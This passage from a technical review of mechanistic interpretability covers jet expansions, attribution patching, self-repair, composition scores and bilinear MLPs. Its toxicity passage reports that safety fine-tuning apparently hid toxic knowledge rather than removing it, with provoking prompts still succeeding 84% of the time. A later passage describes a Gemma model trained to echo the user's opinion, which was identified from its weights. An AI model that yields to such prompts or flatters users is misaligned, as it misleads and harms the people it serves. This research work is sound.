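|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
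| 1 | 24 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 276 | 0.04 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 10,626 | 0.0016 | 17.0 |
| 8 | 735,471 | 0.0000026 | 1.9 |
| Any number | 16,777,216 | | 79.5 |

The direct path is the largest, but it makes up just over 1% of the total. Each path through four sublayers is 625 times smaller, yet together these paths contribute 17 times as much as the direct path. Even if all the paths pointed in random directions, the omitted ones would have a combined length of about 1.25, against 1 for the direct path. In a trained model the paths are neither aligned nor random, and the sublayers differ in strength, so the table shows only that the largest path can still be a small part of the output.

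### Jet expansions

Splitting a network into paths is exact only if every layer is linear. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends this decomposition to nonlinear layers and tracks the remainder. It uses jets, which are Taylor series cut off after order $k$ and treated as functions. An order-0 jet is the original function's value at a chosen centre, and an order-1 jet adds the linear term.

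The difficulty is that a nonlinear layer receives a sum, say $x_1$ from the embedding and $x_2$ from the first layer, and its output doesn't split into a part for each. Chen and colleagues take a jet at each of the two centres and average them:

$$f(x_1+x_2)=w_1\,\text{jet}_kf(x_1)+w_2\,\text{jet}_kf(x_2)+\text{remainder},\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

Each jet estimates $f$ at $x_1+x_2$. The equation always holds because the remainder includes all of the jets' error. Repeating this expansion at every layer rewrites a nonlinear network as $2^L$ paths plus a remainder. For a linear network, the remainder is zero for jets of order 1 or higher, and the paths are the ones counted above.

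Raising the order of the jets can increase the remainder. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from the embedding and −1 from the first layer, so its input and output are both 2. With equal weights, the order-0 jets give (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, which leaves a remainder of 0.5. The order-1 jets are the tangent at 3, which gives 2, and the tangent at −1, which gives 0. Their average is 1, so the remainder grows to 1. It stays at 1 for every higher order because all further derivatives are zero. Putting all the weight on the first centre removes this remainder. Chen and colleagues assume smooth functions, which excludes ReLU, but they also warn that the remainder need not vanish as the order rises. They describe the method as a way of rewriting a network, not an approximation of it.

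Several methods described earlier are order-0 expansions, including the logit lens, whose only centre is the intermediate stream. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens works badly, higher orders gave more meaningful readouts. Averaged over 100 sentences, the logits of the expansions had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the logits of several GPT models. However, cosine similarity does not measure differences in size, and the method allows the weights to be fitted to each input to make the remainder small.

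Jet expansions can also describe a model without any input text. Chen and colleagues kept only the paths that involve no attention and evaluated them for every pair of tokens. In Llama 2 7B, this linked some MLPs to suffixes such as "-ing" and "-ity", and ablating those MLPs lowered the suffixes' logits by about 10 and 12.

Paths through single attention heads were much less informative. In OLMo-7B, one head in the first layer seemed to complete "into account", and another seemed to combine numbers into dates. Ablating them lowered the relevant logits by only 0.0001 and 0.0093. Chen and colleagues suggest that several components do the same job, and note that they left out every path that also passes through an MLP.

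The same omission weakens their conclusion about toxicity. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, whose score on a test of toxic output had fallen from 21.25 to 0. In the two-token paths, the total probability of toxic word pairs hardly changed (0.03445 and 0.03377). They took this as a sign that fine-tuning had hidden the toxic knowledge without removing it. Prompts chosen to provoke toxic text support this, since they still succeeded 84% of the time on the chat version, compared with 88% on the original. But the two-token paths alone couldn't show a change that fine-tuning made in attention.

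### Attribution patching by component

Attribution patching linearizes everything downstream of a component, so it accumulates errors from all the remaining layers. *RelP* compares it with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs of the "John and Mary" type, in which the patch prompt swaps the two names. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the effects measured by activation patching for attribution patching (AtP) and for relevance patching (RelP), the variant that freezes or rescales the nonlinear operations.

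| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
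| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

In six of the eight models, attribution patching is accurate for attention outputs, but it is usually much worse for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, much of the inaccuracy comes from the first MLP, which acts as an extension of the embedding. Every later layer uses its output, so the effect of a patch there passes through nearly all of the network's nonlinear operations. Pearson correlation gives large values a lot of weight, so one badly estimated component can greatly reduce it.

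Relevance patching does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the same amount of computation. In these experiments, it modifies the gradient by holding the LayerNorm scales and activation function gates constant and applying the half rule in gated MLPs. It leaves the gradient through the attention softmax unchanged.

A frozen gate predicts interventions better than the true derivative, possibly because interventions tend to make large changes. Take $f(x)=x\cdot x$ at $x=3$. If a patch changes $x$ from 3 to 0, the output falls by 9. The frozen map $3x$ predicts this correctly, while the derivative predicts a fall of 18. The derivative is more accurate for small changes, but replacing one name with another is probably more like the change from 3 to 0.

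The experiments apply all the rules together, so they don't show which one helps most. Freezing the LayerNorm scale may matter less than freezing the gates, since Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. The correlations also ignore constant factors, so estimates that were all exactly double the measured effects would still have a correlation of 1. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even relevance patching explains only 30 to 39% of the variance in the measured effects.

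### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Another way to handle a large patch is to take the gradient at several points along the way. Integrated gradients averages it over the straight line from the original activation $a$ to the patched one, $a+\delta$:

$$\Delta=\int_0^1\nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt\;\approx\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla M\!\left(a+\tfrac kK\delta\right)\cdot\delta$$

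The integral is exact, so the only error comes from using a finite number of steps $K$. For the earlier ReLU neuron, whose input falls from 1 to −2, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore ⅓, which gives the correct change of ⅓ × (−3) = −1, while the ordinary gradient gives −3.

Each step of integrated gradients needs its own forward and backward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that running the method on a model with 8 billion parameters or more takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Relevance patching may make this computation unnecessary in some cases. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, it found circuits of sparse autoencoder features about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps. Faithfulness here is the share of the model's performance that remains when every feature outside the circuit is set to its average.

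Zhang and Wang instead add the leading error term to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_2=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

One more backward pass computes the extra term without writing out the matrix $H$. For $x\cdot x$, with $x$ falling from 3 to 0, the term is +9 and corrects the estimate from −18 to −9. Dividing the size of the extra term by that of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, here 0.5, meaning the estimate may be off by half its value. A researcher can screen all the components with attribution patching and correct only those with high scores.

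For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into $K$ steps and apply the correction at each one, so the bound on the remaining error falls as $1/K^2$. In the saturated softmax example from the first section, where the score falls from 10 to −10, a single second-order step predicts about 1% of the true shift in attention, while five steps recover 86%. In their hardest setting, the stepwise correction was more accurate than integrated gradients with less than a third of the computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%. Using the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function instead gave errors above 750%, because most of the relevant curvature lies in the later layers.

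The correction applies to one component at a time. If a researcher patches components $i$ and $j$ together, the error also contains the interaction $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$. Computing this term for all pairs would take a number of operations quadratic in the number of components.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A small error in the linear estimate of later layers can hide an important component. Suppose a neuron raises a logit by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated indirect effect is −0.9975 and the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

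To catch such cases, *AtP* introduces GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the indirect effect in the example runs through one layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer leaves the full direct effect of 1.00, and the average comes to about 0.09. The true effect is 0.05, so the estimate is inaccurate, but it is large enough that the neuron won't be overlooked. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop sharply raised the ranking of three neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The correction is less useful when estimates are averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

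### Self-repair

A direct effect and an opposing indirect effect also produce self-repair, in which later components make up for a component that researchers have removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DLA}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when they replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and $\Delta\text{DLA}$ is the change in the head's direct logit attribution. They call this attribution the direct effect, although it uses the frozen final LayerNorm scale. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

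Rushing and Nanda ran this test on individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated for the removal, but the amount varied so much between tokens that they doubt a single mechanism could explain it. On some tokens, the logit even rose when they removed a head that had been raising it.

Part of the repair happens without any later attention or MLP layer. If $\sigma$ is the final LayerNorm scale before the removal and $\sigma'$ the scale after it, then for a head in the last layer of a model with parallel attention

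$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it lowers the scale by 2%. The amplification adds about 0.3 to the logit and the loss of the head's contribution subtracts about 0.51, so the logit falls by only about 0.2. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Replacing the head's output with zeros instead lowered the scale on all of them.

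Estimates of LayerNorm's share depend on the measure. Rushing and Nanda report about 30%, but they describe it once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair, and call it a rough indication. They also clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100%, which turns negative values into zeros and may raise the average. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to renormalization. The gap between the two estimates may come mostly from the second paper's metric, the difference between the logits for "true" and "false", because a change of scale affects that difference much less than it affects a single logit.

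The remaining repair comes from components that respond to the removal. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons account for much of it. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, but the neuron varied across tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

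A linear map can include anti-erasure if the response is proportional to the removed signal, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that it is. They used statements that come in true and false versions, and found one or two neurons in each of four models that carry just over half of the model's verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they varied it by a dose $\lambda$, from 1 (the normal value) through 0 (the midpoint between the two versions) to −1 (the value on the opposite statement). The contribution of a later component then follows

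$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

For example, with $\text{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-3$, a component lowers the verdict's score by 2 in the normal model and raises it by 1 when the signal is removed. It appears to act as a backup, although $\gamma$ is the same in both cases. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91.

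This would make self-repair predictable from a local linear map, within limits. The response levels off beyond $\lambda=-1$, and ablating with zeros or averages can produce a different dose on every prompt. That could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only prompts with a matched opposite and selected components that already promote or suppress words for truth, so their result may not extend to most text.

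Weight-based analysis can miss backup behavior when the signal reaches the backup component indirectly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. As the researchers removed ten of these heads from Pythia-410M one by one, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped doing so. When the researchers cut only the direct path, by subtracting the retrieval heads' output from what selected later heads read, the backup heads hardly responded or contributed slightly less than before. The virtual weights between the retrieval heads and the backup heads describe only this direct path, so they would not have predicted the backup.

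## How well do weight products predict what a model does?

Weight products can't predict backup behaviour that reaches a head indirectly, but they may predict which components work together directly. Several studies have ranked pairs of components by their weight products and checked the rankings against the running model.

### The composition score and its chance level

Most of these rankings use the composition score from the section on LayerNorm, $C=\|RW\|_F/(\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F)$, where the earlier component writes to the stream with the matrix $W$ and the later component reads from it with the matrix $R$. The score lies between 0 and 1. In the first section's toy model, the squared entries sum to 9 for $RW$, 4 for $R$ and 6 for $W$, so $C^2 = 9/24 = 0.375$.

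Whether 0.375 is high depends on what unrelated matrices would score. Wang, who extends the score to neurons and embeddings and calls it the coupling coefficient, rewrites it as

$$C^2=\sum_{k,l}p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight that lies in its $k$-th main input direction, $q_l$ is the writer's share in its $l$-th main output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two directions. $C^2$ is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines. The squared cosines between any direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages $1/d$. The chance level of $C^2$ is therefore $1/d$ for any pair of matrices. The toy model has three dimensions, so its $C^2$ of 0.375 is barely above the chance level of 0.333, even though neuron A writes in exactly the direction that neuron C reads. In GPT-2 small, the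 chance level is 1/768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

A pair of attention heads has three composition scores, for queries, keys and values. These scores come from the products $W_{QK}^\top W_{OV}$, $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ and $W_{OV}W_{OV}$ respectively, where the first factor belongs to the later head. The key score should be high when the earlier head is a previous-token head and the later one is an induction head, and it was in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues.

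Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated this on another two-layer model without MLPs. Their projection kernel was high for both previous-token heads paired with the strongest induction head and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs and was also relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose a head attends from position $i$ to position $j$, and a later component reads the result at $i$. The later component receives

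$$\frac{A_{ij}}{\sigma_w\,\sigma_r}\;R\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_r$ are the LayerNorm scales at which the head and the later component read the stream. The composition score uses only $RW_{OV}$. It leaves out the attention weight $A_{ij}$, which may be close to zero on every text, and the stream $x_j$, which may contain nothing in the directions the head reads.

Leaving out the LayerNorm scales doesn't change the ranking of the writers into a single reader. But Wang notes that each step in a chain of connections has its own scale, so the strength of the chain becomes more uncertain with every step.

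Dividing by the norms also removes the strength of the writer. If every entry of $W$ were a thousand times smaller, the signal would shrink by the same factor but $C$ would stay the same. $C$ also has no sign, so a head that raises a later head's attention to a token gets the same score as one that lowers it by the same amount.

### A map of every connection

After folding and centering all the weights, Wang computed the score for every pair of a writer and a later reader in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The writers and readers are heads, neurons, and the embedding, position and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs and the largest Pythia has 134 billion. Rewriting the norms as products of small matrices, 64 numbers wide in GPT-2 small, makes it feasible to compute all the scores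 on one consumer GPU, in 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for the largest Pythia.

For each pair of heads, Wang calculated how many standard deviations $C^2$ lies from $1/d$, the value expected by chance. The standard deviation comes from randomly rotating one head's directions. Averaged over the three kinds of connection, 70 to 89% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations from chance, depending on the model. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small.

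| The earlier head's output feeds the later head's | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

In a pair below chance, the write and read directions are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. Before training, only 2 to 3% of pairs lie more than two standard deviations from chance on either side. In Pythia-160m, 61% of key connections were above chance after 1,000 training steps and none were below. Pairs below chance became common between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

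These percentages are a poor measure of how strong the connections are. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each used 64 directions equally. By Wang's variance formula, the standard deviation of $C^2$ would be 0.000026. Among key connections above chance, the median is 16 standard deviations above it, so its $C^2$ would be 0.0017, compared with 0.0013 by chance. Two heads that share 2 of their 64 directions and are otherwise randomly oriented would reach 0.0017. Real heads use some directions much more than others, which increases the standard deviation, so 16 standard deviations correspond to more overlap than in this example.

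Two heads may still communicate when their overlap is small. Wang cites *Talking Heads* by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), which showed that specific pairs of distant heads communicate over low-rank channels, which use only a few of the stream's directions. A score for the whole matrix averages such a channel with all the directions the two heads don't share.

Departures from chance are rarer but larger among neurons. The score for two neurons is the absolute cosine between one's output vector and the other's input vector. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 of the 623 million neuron pairs have a cosine of at least 0.2, compared with 14 expected by chance, and 2,066 have a cosine of at least 0.5.

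### Finding the induction heads in the map

Because 47% of GPT-2 small's head connections are significantly above chance, Wang uses a stricter standard to decide which ones to draw, keeping only outliers among connections of the same kind that span the same number of layers. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 connections. An algorithm then groups the heads so that those in the same group have many connections to each other. One of the five groups has 30 heads, including all five induction heads, in all ten runs. Head 11 in layer 4, a previous-token head, has the highest key score of any writer into each of these induction heads.

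Wang describes this as recovering the induction circuit "blind". The grouping uses only weights, but Wang identified the induction heads by running the model on repeated random tokens. Without that step, the map would show five groups of connected heads but not what any of them does. The top rank of head 11 in layer 4 is also less specific than it looks, because Yamagiwa and colleagues found with their own measure that this head and one other in layer 4 score high with many later heads.

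To test whether the group matters, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The benefit from copying, measured as the loss on the first block minus the loss on the second, is 12.4 nats for GPT-2 small. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this benefit. Replacing the outputs of other sets of heads in the group removed less.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Copying lost | Random sets of the same size and layers, median | Random sets, largest |
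|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The random sets show that removing an arbitrary 30 heads from these layers doesn't stop the copying. But the result may still depend mostly on the heads that Wang had already identified by running the model. A fairer comparison for the map would remove the five induction heads and the previous-token head along with 24 random heads. Removing the map's 24 other heads alone did less damage than removing one of the random sets. Their effect shows only when the previous-token head is removed too, and the loss is then far larger than the sum of the losses from removing the 24 heads and the previous-token head separately. Wang takes this as a sign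 that several heads can do the same job.

The results for the other models depend on which random heads one compares with.

| Model | Heads in the group | Copying lost | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
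| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means the repeated block became harder to predict than the first one. The result clearly holds in GPT-2 medium. The GPT-Neo test is uninformative because removing random heads does nearly as much damage, and Wang treats this as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the group makes up 43% of all heads, and the random sets matched by layer inevitably contain half of the group.

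A second experiment comes closer to testing the ranking. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they write into the five induction heads. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced copying by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets. Removing the top 100 reduced it by only 0.6%. The high-ranked neurons therefore mattered as a group, but no small set of them was critical.

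### Deleting two directions

Wang also used the scores to look for directions in the residual stream that the whole model uses. For each direction, the method adds up the strength of its coupling to every head's query, key, value and output matrices and to the model's input and output matrices. It takes the ten directions with the highest totals and keeps the two that encode position most strongly relative to token identity, because copying depends on token positions. Deleting these two directions from the stream before every layer reduced copying by 82 to 96% in six models, while deleting two random directions reduced it by at most 3%.

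The next table compares them with the two directions along which the activations vary most and with the two main directions of the position vectors. Each cell gives the share of copying lost and the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Wang's directions | Main activation directions | Main position directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 31.3%, +0.4 |
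| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 2.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 2.0%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 32.1%, +4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 87.9%, +6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 68.1%, +9.3 |

In the GPT-2 models, Wang's directions stop most of the copying and do much less general damage than the main activation directions. This is good evidence that the weights contain information about what copying depends on.

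The Pythia results are much weaker evidence. The loss rises by 8 to 10 nats, which brings the models close to uniform guessing (about 10.8 nats), and a model that can't predict anything can't copy either. Wang argues that copying specifically has stopped because the loss on the second block rises almost to the level of the first, but a generally broken model would show the same pattern. Comparing with random directions doesn't settle this, because the stream hardly uses them. In Pythia-6.9B, Wang's plane also contains a direction that is close (cosine 0.84) to one in the plane of the two stream entries with the largest activations. Deleting that direction changes the LayerNorm scale in every layer.

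The Pythia directions don't come from the weights alone, either. Pythia has no position vectors in its weights, so Wang estimated them by running the model on random tokens. GPT-Neo is missing from the table because deleting two random directions already removes 60 to 98% of its copying.

### Two scores, two rankings

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few dominant directions. Their projection kernel treats all directions of a head's matrix equally:

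$$\text{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to and the one that another head reads from, starting with the closest pair of directions. The result ranges from 0 to 64, and it equals the number of shared directions if the two subspaces are otherwise perpendicular.

The two measures rank connections similarly across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, with Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which are the ones a researcher would investigate.

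Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the projection kernel and the composition score against the heads that earlier work had identified by running the model on the "John and Mary" task. Many of the projection kernel's 20 strongest connections of each kind link such heads, including one from a head that suppresses the repeated name to the head that copies the other name. The composition score's top connections often link heads with no known role in the task. For connections through values, though, even the projection kernel gave only one link between two heads with known roles. The test favours the projection kernel for this circuit, but a connection between unlabelled heads isn't necessarily an error, since nobody knows what most of GPT-2 small's heads do.

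Gentile and colleagues test their descriptions of the main directions in CLIP's heads by editing the weights. They report that strengthening or weakening individual directions suppresses unwanted concepts and improves classification without training. These results support their descriptions of what a head writes, but the edits don't test connections between heads.

### Language models that read weights

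In 2026, researchers also began to test whether a large language model can work out what a network does from its weights. Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the tests with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using newly trained networks, more attempts, and grading rules fixed in advance. The table gives the results for reading weights without running the network.

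| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which head of a small transformer copies repeated text? | 15 of 15 |
| What language did that transformer learn? | 5 of 15 |
| Which of two Gemma 3 270M models repeats the user's opinion? | 6 of 6 |
| Which Atari game does a network play? | 14 of 20 |
| Which simple control task does a network solve? | 7 of 20, then 6 of 20 with a different input format |
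| Which shape does an image generator draw? | 9 of 15 |
| Is the network untrained? | 10 of 10 |

The first two rows concern three four-layer transformers, one trained on Python code, one on romanized Japanese and one on English. Kundu removed their embedding and unembedding matrices. Claude could compute anything from the remaining weights but couldn't run any layer. In every run it multiplied the heads' matrices, computed composition scores and compared them with random matrices, although the prompt did not suggest this. It always named the head that Kundu had measured to be the induction head. For the Python and English models it usually named two or three others, all with lower but still above-average induction scores. It never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, which is in the third layer, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

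Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so the five correct answers provide no evidence. Weight products can show that a head copies tokens even when the tokens are unknown. The tokens' meanings depend on the matrices that Kundu had removed.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split between structure and meaning when testing Claude on small image classifiers without tools. Claude correctly separated the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, into a group of four (the vehicles) and a group of six (the animals). When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude found the four vehicle outputs in their new places but named them according to the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.6%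 accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. Most of these tests were single runs, and calculating through 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader.

### Channels the weights permit and channels the model uses

Kundu's Gemma experiment shows that weight analysis can correctly identify a model's behavior and still miss the mechanism. The experiment used pairs of models, one trained to answer correctly and the other to repeat the user's suggested answer. From the weights alone, Claude looked for late heads that would copy answer labels such as "B" if they attended to them, and picked the right model each time. It attributed the difference between the models to heads in the last two layers. On 200 new prompts, those heads put only 8% of their attention on the user's suggestion, too little to pass Kundu's test in any of the six runs.

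When Claude could also see attention patterns on its own prompts, it named heads in the twelfth and thirteenth layers, and all six answers passed. The late heads may still contribute, because an attention test can't confirm what a head copies and Kundu did not ablate them. But the copying matrices show only what a head would copy if it attended to a label.

A composition score of exactly zero means $RW=0$, so nothing the writer adds can reach the reader directly on any input. A high score doesn't prove that the writer's output does reach the reader, just as a large weight between two transcoder features doesn't prove that they are ever active together.

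Showing that a model uses a connection requires activations. Wang found that on ordinary text, the activations of neuron pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This makes it unlikely that most of these connections are unused, but two neurons can also be correlated because both respond to the same earlier components. Wang's interventions remove whole heads, neurons or directions, along with every connection through them. Path patching could instead cut one connection at a time in a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring pairs, which would show how well the score predicts the effect of each cut.

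## Can a model be built so that the weight products are exact?

Researchers can build a model from operations that matrix algebra handles exactly, instead of approximating a transformer's nonlinear operations. Baroni and colleagues did this for one operation by removing LayerNorm's division from GPT-2. MLPs and attention need larger changes.

### Bilinear MLPs

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) removes the Swish function from the gated MLPs used in models such as Llama. A neuron $a$ with input vectors $w_a$ and $v_a$ then has activation $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$.

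Suppose a later component reads the direction $u$ from the stream. Neuron $a$ reaches it with an ordinary virtual weight $c_a$, the dot product of $u$ with the neuron's output vector. The component therefore receives

$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^\top\Big(\sum_a c_a\,w_av_a^\top\Big)x$$

The matrix in brackets comes from the weights alone. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the strength with which the product $x_jx_k$ contributes. Since $x_jx_k=x_kx_j$, replacing the entries $(j,k)$ and $(k,j)$ with their average changes nothing, and it makes the matrix symmetric. Call the result $Q$. A symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1, each with a real eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

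$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each term involves a single direction of the input, and the sum is exactly what the layer writes along $u$.

In two dimensions, let $x_1$ be 1 if the text contains "not" and $x_2$ be 1 if it contains a negative word such as "bad". One neuron with $w=(1,0)$, $v=(0,1)$ and $c=1$ computes $x_1x_2$, so its matrix before and after averaging is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

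The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue 0.5 and (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −0.5.

| Input | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" only, (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| "bad" only, (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either word alone activates both eigenvectors equally and the terms cancel. Only the combination produces an output.

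The matrix also predicts the effect of any change $\delta$ to the layer's input:

$$(x+\delta)^\top Q(x+\delta)-x^\top Qx=2x^\top Q\delta+\delta^\top Q\delta$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate, and the second is Zhang and Wang's curvature correction. Together they are exact here, even for large changes, whereas in an ordinary MLP some error would remain.

This holds for one layer at a time. Pearce and colleagues changed only the MLPs of a Llama-style architecture in their language models, so the softmax and the normalization scale remain. The scale is now squared in the MLP output because $x$ appears twice. Stacking layers also raises the degree of the polynomial. Two bilinear MLPs in a row give products of up to four inputs, and twelve give products of up to 4,096.

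*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the idea to attention by replacing the softmax pattern with the product of two linear patterns. Each pattern multiplies a query by a key, so the product of two patterns and a value is a polynomial of degree five. The paper cites earlier work in which such models perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. A whole model of this kind is also a polynomial in its inputs, but it has far too many coefficients to write out, so the paper uses a compressed form.

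### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce and colleagues first trained a network with a single bilinear layer on the MNIST digits. They computed $Q$ for the output direction of each digit and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two to the lower part of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In models trained without added input noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels at the image's edge, a sign of overfitting.

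Pearce and colleagues also took up a public interpretability challenge, in which a network answers "true" if an image resembles a hidden target image or the target's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method did not work on the challenge's network, so they trained a bilinear substitute on the same task. It had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target. The negative also counts because the network squares the match between the input and the eigenvector.

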